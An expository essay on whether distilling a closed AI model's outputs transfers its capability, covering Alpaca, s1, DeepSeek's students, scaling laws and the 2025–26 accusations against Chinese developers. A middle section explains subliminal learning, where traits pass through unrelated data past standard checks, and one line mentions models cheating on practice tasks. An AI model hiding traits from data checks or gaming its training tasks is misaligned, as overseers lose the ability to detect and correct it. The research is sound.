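Alpaca showed many people how cheap distillation could be. It was made by training LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion weights, on 52,000 answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Collecting the answers cost less than $500, and training took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. Taori and colleagues compared the two models blind on everyday tasks such as writing emails, and preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a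 problem* reported that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saw the low price as a threat to companies like OpenAI.

The evaluation was weak. Five of Alpaca's developers judged the answers, and they gave no score for LLaMA before the training, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Alpaca also often made things up, such as that Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania. It had clearly learned to follow instructions the way its teacher model did, but comparing short, well-written answers is a poor test of whether it had learned anything harder.

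Reasoning models provide better evidence because their tests have definite answers. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and software rewards it for correct answers. The company then trained six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples that it says were generated with R1. About 600,000 contained reasoning, mostly in mathematics and code, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. By DeepSeek's figures, the examples total about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03 percent of the 14.8 trillion used to pre-train R1's base model. DeepSeek put the cost of creating them at $10,000, compared with $284,000 for the reinforcement learning runs behind R1 and its predecessor, but its cost table does not include training the smaller models.

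The s1 project used far less. Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. At $2 an hour per processor, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own, that would cost about $14, excluding the traces and failed experiments.

The table shows the percentage of questions that s1 and DeepSeek's student model of the same size answered correctly on each test. AIME is the 30-question exam for American high-school students mentioned above. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions.

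| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before distillation | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| s1 (1,000 examples) | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, made to reason for longer | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student (800,000 examples) | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, that student's teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

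DeepSeek's student model closed about 86 percent of the gap to its teacher, R1, on AIME, 77 percent on MATH-500 and 58 percent on GPQA. These percentages are approximate because DeepSeek trained the student from the plain base model, while the "before" scores come from a version that Qwen's developers had already trained to follow instructions. The percentages may also be too high, since a later table by Muennighoff and colleagues gives the student a lower AIME 2024 score of 58.3. On the 2025 exam, which came out after the student's release, the table gives it 49.6 against 70.0 for R1. Even by these lower figures, the student gained a lot from text alone.

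The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME, 28.9 percent to 9.3, but lost on the science questions, 33.8 to 49.9. The ability to work carefully through a problem seems to transfer more readily than broad knowledge of science.

The most important comparison for leakage is with reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-weight base model for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems, without a teacher. The resulting model did much worse than the distilled student on every test. A developer with R1's answers could therefore skip a large amount of expensive trial and error and end up with a better model. DeepSeek added that going beyond the current frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, so its students are good evidence of copying, as distinguished earlier, but not of building.

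The s1 result is more surprising and harder to interpret. Training on a thousand examples raised the student's score from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 15, or 17 when it reasoned for longer. Its teacher scored 18. But the examples contain only 4.7 million tokens, which is hardly enough to teach a model mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that pre-training had already exposed the student to a great deal of reasoning and that their examples only activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

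That weakens the claim that the capability travelled in the outputs, but it may not reassure a provider much, because the customer still ends up with a model that can do what it could not do before. Some of the hidden ability may also have come from earlier outputs. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages it used for pre-training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which its base model may have learned indirectly, though it says it did not include them on purpose. If this happens often, outputs can pass on capability even when nobody intends to distil a model.

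### Why worked solutions teach more than answers

In one of the AIME questions in *s1*, Alice and Bob take turns removing either one or four counters from a pile. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The problem is to find how many pile sizes up to 2,024 let Bob always win, and the answer is 809. A student model that sees only the question and "809" learns almost nothing it can use on the next problem. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it carries at most about ten bits of information, and the student could just memorise it.

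The worked solution is much more useful. It starts with small piles and shows that the player about to move loses at 2, 5, 7, 10 and 12. These numbers are all either multiples of five or two more than a multiple of five, and extending the pattern gives 404 losing piles of the first kind and 405 of the second. Each of these steps is useful in other problems. The student can also learn from every token, and DeepSeek's mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens.

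Traces also help because a language model does only a limited amount of calculation before it produces each token. A small model can't solve the whole problem within that limit, so it can't give "809" straight away. A trace breaks the problem into steps the student can manage, and the student learns to write out intermediate results and build on them.

If the method is what matters, a trace should be useful even when its conclusion is wrong. The s1 data support this, since only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 solutions were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept the wrong ones to capture the reasoning process.

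*The Distillation Game* (2026) compared training on traces with training on bare answers, using newer commercial models as teachers. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with three billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it scored 0.76 percent before training and 3.43 percent after training on questions and answers alone. After training on traces, it scored 51.75 percent with Gemini 3 Flash as the teacher, 53.57 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.78 percent with GPT-5.4 mini. The starting score is so low that the student was probably failing to give answers in a usable form, and fixing that may account for part of the improvement. But training on bare answers gave it the same opportunity to learn the form, and raised its score by less than three percentage points.

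The results were much weaker on the harder MATH problems. Training on bare answers raised the student's score from 1.01 percent to 11.25 percent, and training on traces raised it to between 12.09 and 16.33 percent, depending on the teacher. A student this small apparently learns little from good explanations of hard problems.

Larger student models can use outputs that smaller ones struggle with. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measured how reliably models could continue a sampled piece of reasoning from a partial beginning. A model with 0.6 billion weights recovered 71 percent on average, one with 1.7 billion recovered 85 percent, and one with 4 billion recovered 92 percent. Most of the improvement was on traces that the smallest model found difficult. This suggests that the student model causes part of the apparent limit on what outputs can transfer, and open-weight students keep getting better.

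Training on reasoning traces is now a standard technique. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes it as a practical way to give smaller models strong reasoning ability without reinforcement learning.

### Unrelated data and content filters

A provider cannot always control what leaks by restricting what its model talks about, because the model's outputs can pass on traits unrelated to their topic. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called subliminal learning, in a 2025 experiment. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They then ask it for something unrelated, such as continuing a series of numbers, and train a student model on the results. When they ask the student about cats, it can show the same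 trait, although the training data never mentioned them.

The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start with weights w, and a small change d gives the teacher its trait, so its weights become w + d. For any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by roughly Jd, where J is a matrix describing how the output responds to changes in the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a small multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and d is proportional to |Jd|², which can't be negative. So, to a first approximation, copying the teacher on any prompt, including one about numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves it where it is. The argument fails if the two models began with different weights, because the same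 change d would have a different effect in the student.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found further signs that the signal lies in the structure of the weights and not in the meaning of the text. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. They concluded that standard checks of training data would miss the signal. Measuring how the data would change a model's weights might detect it, but someone who only reads the outputs can't do that.

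Providers probably don't need to worry much in the ordinary case. The experiment concerned traits such as a fondness for cats, and passing on skill in chemistry through lists of numbers would be a much bigger step. A customer of a closed service also usually has no copy of the provider's base model. The danger is greater if the provider has released an open-weight model from the same base. The need for a shared base may also be weaker than it first appeared. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* cites work from 2026 in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

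Hinton and colleagues had found a simpler case in which filtering failed ten years earlier. They removed every picture of a 3 from the data they used to train a student on a teacher's probabilities. After they adjusted one setting that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for pictures of other digits. They chose the adjustment using the test data, which makes the result look better than it otherwise would. A customer who receives only text would find this kind of information harder to get.

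For most providers, the main difficulty is that harmless answers can transfer capability too. The s1 examples are largely mathematics problems that no sensible filter would block, yet they improved the student's general reasoning, including its score on doctoral-level science questions. Some of the examples were about science, so not all of that improvement came from mathematics. A filter can withhold a particular fact or procedure, such as a recipe for a toxin, but it can do little about a general skill that shows in nearly every good answer without also removing what customers pay for.

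### The argument in premises

The case for leakage can now be put as an argument with four premises:

1. A model's capability consists in the outputs it gives to different inputs.
2. A customer can choose the inputs and collect samples of those outputs.
3. What a customer can sample, a student model can learn.
4. Customers can get hold of a suitable base model and enough computing power to train it.

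If all four are true, a provider that answers enough queries hands over the capability itself, whatever the contract says.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. A capable model can also improve or adapt, but those abilities show up in its outputs too. The second is true of any useful service, although a provider can limit the number of queries and hide part of each answer. The fourth already holds for many organisations. Alpaca cost under $600, and the base models for all three projects were available from other developers. The fourth premise is less certain for a country with few AI processors, or for a capability that only a very large student model could hold.

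The third premise, that the student does well even on inputs nobody sent to the teacher, is the most open to dispute. Alpaca can't establish this because its evaluation was too easy, and several studies have found that such imitation is shallow. s1 can't establish it either if its student already had the ability. The best support is DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student, which beat the same base model trained by reinforcement learning alone, on problems that DeepSeek had tried to keep out of the training data. But the student stayed behind its teacher on every test, most clearly in science. Defending the premise in full would require showing that more or better-chosen samples can close the remaining gap, and that this also works for capabilities a base model has hardly begun to acquire.

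## The case that copying from outputs has narrow limits

Sceptics accept that a student model can learn from a teacher's answers, but doubt that it learns much beyond the questions the teacher was asked, or gains abilities that its base model didn't nearly have already. The argument took shape in 2023, when many people believed, because of Alpaca and similar models, that a few hundred dollars could buy something close to ChatGPT.

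### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested the idea by building their own imitations of ChatGPT. They gathered ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 dialogues from the website ShareGPT, and trained base models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of this text. About 70 paid raters compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. They judged roughly 70 percent of the best imitation's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

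On tests with definite answers, however, the broad imitations did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes did worse. These tests covered general knowledge, coding and factual questions. The table shows the largest model's results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model, 13 billion weights | 20% |
| After training on broad ChatGPT conversations | 15% |
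| After training on 6,000 factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 27% |
| ChatGPT | 31% |

The imitations had learned ChatGPT's style. With the most training data, they used a list in 81 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did, up from 13 percent for the base model. When asked a second time, ChatGPT used one again in 83 percent. Raters without expert knowledge seem to have taken fluent, well-organised answers for correct ones. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that pre-training gives a model most of its capability, and that training on a modest number of outputs mainly draws out capability it already has.

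Copying ChatGPT's answers to 6,000 factual questions closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the base model and ChatGPT. This counts against the sceptics' case, because it shows that even in 2023 copying worked well on the kind of question the copier had asked.

The broad conclusion did not last. Gudibande and colleagues found no improvement in problem solving, but within two years s1 and DeepSeek's student models had made large gains on mathematics exams, where a confident tone does not raise the score. The newer models were trained on long worked solutions instead of finished chat answers, and they started from much better base models. Gudibande and colleagues had written that a more capable base model could close the gap, and they had advised open developers to work on base models instead of imitation.

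Their finding about facts has also held up fairly well. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) continued training a student with one billion weights, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, with and without a teacher's probabilities. The teacher improved the student's reasoning but slowed its learning of facts. When this continued training began, the student had already learned 67 percent of the facts in the fifth of facts where the teacher was most confident, but only 5 percent in the fifth where it was least confident. On the facts that remained, the teacher spread its probability over several answers, which gave the student a signal about half as strong as the original text would have. A customer who receives only text would probably have the same problem, because sampled answers follow the teacher's probabilities.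 He, Yen and colleagues recovered nearly all the lost factual learning by using the teacher only where it was confident and ordinary text elsewhere.

Some researchers still argue that students copy the surface of reasoning. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) measured how closely models tracked the difficulty that people have with the same problems. The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for its students, lower than the 0.53 of their base models. The students also resembled R1 slightly less than their base models did, though that difference could be chance. *ReJump* (2025), which maps a model's reasoning as a tree of attempted steps, found that in most comparisons students resembled their teachers more than their base models did. But each of the students' attempts at a solution was less likely to succeed than the base model's. The students scored higher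 overall because they made more attempts, and more varied ones, before answering, which is a real gain in ability even if it comes more from persistence than from deeper understanding.

### The same outputs in different students

If outputs carried a capability by themselves, different student models trained on the same outputs should end up with similar abilities. Yang, Lai and colleagues (*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, 2026) had 11 teacher models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five base models on each teacher's solutions. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests for two of the teachers, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen-3-4B-Thinking (4 billion).

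| Base model | After R1's solutions | After Qwen-3-4B-Thinking's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 77.1 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 55.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 29.6 | 33.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 28.1 | 28.2 |

After training on R1's solutions, one student model scored 77 and another scored 28. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen-3-4B scored twice as high as LLaMA-3.1-8B with half as many weights. The models' earlier training must account for much of the difference. These are final scores, not gains, so some of the spread existed before distillation, which is roughly the sceptics' point. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) also found that small base models had more trouble with long reasoning traces than instruction-tuned versions did, and that models specialised in mathematics usually had less.

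Distillation may do more than bring out what the base model could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If distillation only made existing skills more reliable, the base model should catch up given enough attempts, but DeepSeek's student with 7 billion weights stayed clearly ahead. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) examined a student of the same kind and another that had trained only on questions its base model could sometimes answer. It concluded that new knowledge from the teacher, not new patterns of reasoning, expanded what a student could solve. So s1's thousand examples may have activated a dormant skill, while DeepSeek's 800,000 probably added something the base model lacked.

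### Teachers that are too strong

The second column of scores is bad news for anyone who thinks the best model leaks the most. A teacher with 4 billion weights matched or beat R1 for every student except the largest, where it was 0.3 points behind. (Qwen's developers use distillation in their own training, so the small teacher may be passing on some of a larger model's skill.)

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this effect with students and teachers of up to 12.6 billion weights. They measured each model by its average loss on ordinary text, where lower is better, and fitted this formula for the student's loss:

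L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, and L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by training on ordinary text alone. N is the student's number of weights, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are positive constants. The last factor shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer, which brings its loss closer to the teacher's. But when the teacher improves, L_T falls and the two middle factors rise, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Past some point, that rise outweighs the fall in L_T, and a better teacher produces a worse student.

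*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that a student's size determines the best size for its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues later found that the teacher's size matters only because it affects the teacher's loss.

Their results also show that, given enough data and computing power, ordinary training always does at least as well as distillation. Ordinary training is also the better choice for someone who wants only one student and would have to train the teacher first. A customer of an AI service avoids that cost because the teacher already exists, so distillation is cheaper up to a threshold that rises with the student's size.

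Using too strong a teacher often reduces the student's gain only modestly. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a student of 1.7 billion weights with teachers that had each seen 300 billion tokens. Compared with ordinary training, a teacher of the student's own size raised the student's accuracy by 4.3 percent, one with 3.8 billion weights by 3.5 percent, and one with 8 billion by 2.8 percent. Both this experiment and Busbridge and colleagues' used the teacher's full probabilities during pre-training, so the exact figures may not carry over to a customer who fine-tunes on text.

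A teacher model also needs to have learned something that the student's own training didn't teach it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that a student learned little from a larger teacher produced by the same training process, even though the teacher scored higher. The student improved much more when that teacher had gone through further reinforcement learning.

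Very small students lose the most. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's student with 7 billion weights scores 13 points lower on the science questions than the one with 32 billion. The paper considers it unlikely that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. The size gap between teacher and student in DeepSeek's best case was smaller than it sounds, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token.

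### Questions nobody asked

The ministry that bought a year of answers about software and draft regulations has nothing in its archive about metallurgy. The evidence is mixed on how far a student model's skill extends beyond its training questions. *Probing to Refine* (2026) found that distilled models generalise less well than their teachers and often fail when a problem is reversed. For example, a student that can work out 5 − 2 = 3 may fail on 3 + 2 = 5. However, training s1 on mostly mathematical examples improved its science score.

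Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 reduced the pre-training computation its student models needed by several orders of magnitude when judged by mathematics problems, but only several-fold when judged by science questions. The author suspects that some distilled models do well on a specific set of tests and less well in general, and guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold but probably less than tenfold.

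A copier can ask the model about more subjects, but that takes work. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo 3 models, writes in *How distillation is used today* that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part of distillation, especially for tasks where a model has to act in a software environment. He thinks distillation is most useful when a developer moves into a new field, such as research-level physics, and needs a first set of examples.

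### Errors on long tasks

A student model trained on its teacher's outputs learns only from situations the teacher reached. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions a novice rarely reaches. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it has no example of how to recover, and further mistakes become more likely.

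Suppose a student model makes an error with probability 0.001 at each step and never recovers. It spends about 5 steps off course on average in a 100-step task, and about 19 in a 200-step task. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off course, because the student has more chances to make an error and more steps left after it does. If it recovered at once, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Real students fall between these extremes, and reasoning traces that include corrections presumably help them recover.

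The usual remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and the teacher grades every token. In a comparison by Qwen's developers, reported by Thinking Machines, a student that had only imitated its teacher scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the student's score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 processor hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800. But this grading requires the probability the teacher gives each token, which a provider can withhold. Li and colleagues also found that the grades become less reliable further into a long answer.

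*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a newer method that doesn't need the teacher's probabilities. The student consults a closed teacher in words during training, and the results are used to score the student's own attempts. Across five kinds of long task, the student then scored 59.8 without help, compared with 55.4 for one that imitated the consulted responses. Compounding errors therefore limit simple imitation, but withholding probabilities doesn't make that limit permanent.

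### The computing cost of a copy

Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Suppose that each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, and that one developer used them all to train a student with 32 billion weights. The total is

16,000,000 × 2,000 = 3.2 × 10¹⁰ tokens.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. The model needs one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as many again. The number of weights here happens to equal the number of tokens, so the copying step takes

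6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 6 × 10²¹ operations.

Pre-training the same student on 18 trillion tokens takes

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about 560 times as many. If a processor does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the copying step costs about $8,500 and the pre-training $4.8 million. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

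The assumed 2,000 tokens may be far too low. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By Thinking Machines' figures, training a student of 8 billion weights on answers to 400,000 prompts took 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, which implies something like 20,000 tokens per prompt. At 25,000 tokens per exchange, the copying step in the example rises to 7.7 × 10²² operations, which is still only about 2 percent of the pre-training.

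Generating a teacher model's answers can take more computation than training a student model on them. In Thinking Machines' example, the teacher used 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations, more than twice as many as the student. When the teacher is a commercial service, the provider's processors do that work and the customer pays fees for it.

By this calculation, copying takes so little computation that the amount required would stop hardly anyone who already has a base model. But training that base model accounts for at least 98 percent of the computation used to produce the finished student, and the copied outputs supplied none of it.

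### Base models that anyone can download

One reply is that a copier can avoid spending the $4.8 million by starting from a free open-weight model. Reactor fuel gives a country with centrifuges a similar head start, but the fuel supplier controls who receives it, whereas an AI provider can't control who uses a base model that another company has published.

This answers much of the sceptics' case, because dependence on a base model protects a provider only if copiers can't get a good one, and for many purposes they can. The answer is weaker for the most advanced capabilities, where even the best open-weight model may have too little capability for the outputs to build on. It also depends on companies continuing to release open-weight models, and their policies change. Epoch AI describes Baidu moving towards open releases, Alibaba showing signs of moving away from them, and Meta going back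 and forth. If all of them stopped, copiers would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind.

Open-weight models can also serve as teachers, which makes a closed provider's outputs less important. Anyone can run Yang and colleagues' small Qwen teacher at home, without an account or a contract. Lambert says that developers of fully open models have had great difficulty using the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected one often works better. A closed service leaks only what its answers can teach beyond the answers of freely available models. That is probably close to nothing for school mathematics, but it could be a great deal for long software tasks or a new field of physics.

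### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Imitation alone gives no particular reason to expect a student model to surpass its teacher. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes a large student that approached but did not exceed R1's performance through imitation. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the student beat R1 on doctoral-level science questions.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, compared distillation and reinforcement learning on the same questions. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. DeepSeek had found that distillation beat reinforcement learning for its student with 32 billion weights. The teachers may explain the difference. DeepSeek's teacher, R1, was far stronger than anything the student could easily become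 by itself, while Javaheri and colleagues mostly used a teacher with 14 billion weights. In both cases, distillation gives the student a better starting point.

Students can occasionally pass a teacher without reinforcement learning of their own. Busbridge and colleagues saw some students reach a lower loss than a weak teacher, although their formula always puts the student's loss above the teacher's. In *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), students overtook teachers of the same size in mathematics and coding. The method pushes the student to differ from a reference model in the same direction as the teacher, but 25 percent further. Pushing 50 percent further could make training unstable. These teachers were versions of the student's own model that had gone through reinforcement learning, and overtaking them is much easier than overtaking another company's best system.

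A copy can overtake the original, but usually through the copier's own training, and the copier may not need the original's outputs to begin with. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) trained a model on varied solutions it had written itself, then applied reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each problem, this model solved more problems than a model that had started from the traces of QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model. Researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning alone can add to a model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reviews studies in which it mostly made existing skills more reliable, and others in which longer, carefully controlled training produced new ones.

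### Building the next model

Outputs show what a finished model does, but not its pre-training data, the software that ran its training or the experiments that failed. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that the big improvements in reasoning models come from reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, and that the hard parts are building varied practice tasks, stopping models from cheating on them and checking answers reliably. A developer has to learn to do these things itself. The author works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models, and so has an interest in playing the practice down. But Lambert similarly points out that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, which another company's model can't do.

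Research takes a lot of computing power too. An Epoch AI article points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs, even though they can learn from what leading companies publish. The article predicts that distillation will reduce but not eliminate a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

A good copy can still help its owner build something better. Lu and Liu found that a teacher model can improve a stronger student. A teacher with 0.7 billion weights, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the accuracy of a student with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 50 billion tokens, by 1.3 percent. A developer could likewise use a copied model as one of the teachers for a larger successor. It could also use the copy for research, though each experiment would still need processors.

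## What the accusations of large-scale distillation show

The main evidence about distillation outside the laboratory comes from the dispute over Chinese AI developers. These companies already had good base models and large engineering teams, and they allegedly set out to learn from their competitors' services. American companies and agencies have made a strong case that several of them collected outputs from American models in bulk, but have published far less about how much the developers gained.

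### OpenAI and DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and technology shares lost almost $1 trillion in value as investors reacted to how little the company said it had spent building the model. Within days, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported that in autumn 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had seen people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API.

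Microsoft had observed heavy use by people of uncertain affiliation, but the link between that use and R1 was an inference. OpenAI said only that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" but didn't describe any. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative* noted that OpenAI had given no proof. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions, and in its own account of R1 it mentions only the unintended exposure to OpenAI's answers described earlier.

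OpenAI was more specific a year later, in a memo to a US House committee dated 12 February 2026. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the company had found accounts associated with DeepSeek employees that tried to get around OpenAI's restrictions, and code that DeepSeek employees had written to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI concluded that DeepSeek was using the outputs to train R1's successor. The newspaper's account does not include the number of queries or an estimate of what they added to any model.

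### What Google and Anthropic counted

On the same day, Google published its Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini model. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks, which Google's analysts took as a sign that someone wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the model's reasoning traces. It attributed such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world but named none of them, so its figures provide little evidence about China in particular.

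Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, gives the most detailed count. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic said it was highly confident in this, partly because technical records that nobody outside the company can check led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

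The last column of the table is a rough estimate based on Nathan Lambert's range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, often with software tools.)

| Company | Exchanges | Main subjects | Tokens, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions | 1.5 to 4 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | 34 to 85 |
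| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | 130 to 325 |

DeepSeek, the best-known company on the list, accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, and MiniMax for nearly four-fifths. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that DeepSeek's share was barely enough for a serious experiment, probably came from a small team and would have a negligible effect on its next model. But he thought the other two companies' combined total could meaningfully improve a model's training after pre-training. For comparison, his own Olmo 3 project used 20 billion tokens of examples at a similar stage.

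Lambert also called quantity a crude measure. The s1 project greatly improved a model's reasoning with 1,000 examples, and by that standard 150,000 is a lot. But the s1 model had far more room to improve at reasoning than DeepSeek's models did in 2026, a year after the company built R1. Training on a new teacher's outputs can also make a student model worse, so a developer has to experiment before a large archive of them is useful.

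The counts also combine different activities. DeepSeek used some of its prompts to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, which differs from training another model to imitate Claude's answers. US agencies later said that MiniMax had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its internal software. That is ordinary use of a model, though the software may have helped MiniMax build its own model.

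MiniMax's behavior suggests that it found the outputs valuable. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers switch to new models too, but MiniMax seems to have wanted the latest outputs for a training run already under way.

Anthropic went further and wrote that Chinese developers' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It published no test of this claim. The obvious test would compare MiniMax's model with a version trained without Claude's outputs, but only MiniMax could produce that version. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and used the same statement to argue for export controls on chips.

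### The US government's accusations

The White House made the accusation official on 23 April 2026, in a memo from Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that he also conceded that the copiers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of the American models.

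Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, on 16 July. Kratsios soon accused the company of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. If he was right about the chips, they, rather than American outputs, would explain part of K3's quality. Hours later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers complained that the accusers had produced no evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

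The fullest official statement came on 8 September from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also listed the subjects each company wanted, including software engineering and mathematics for Moonshot, and software engineering, customer service dialogue and image creation for Alibaba.

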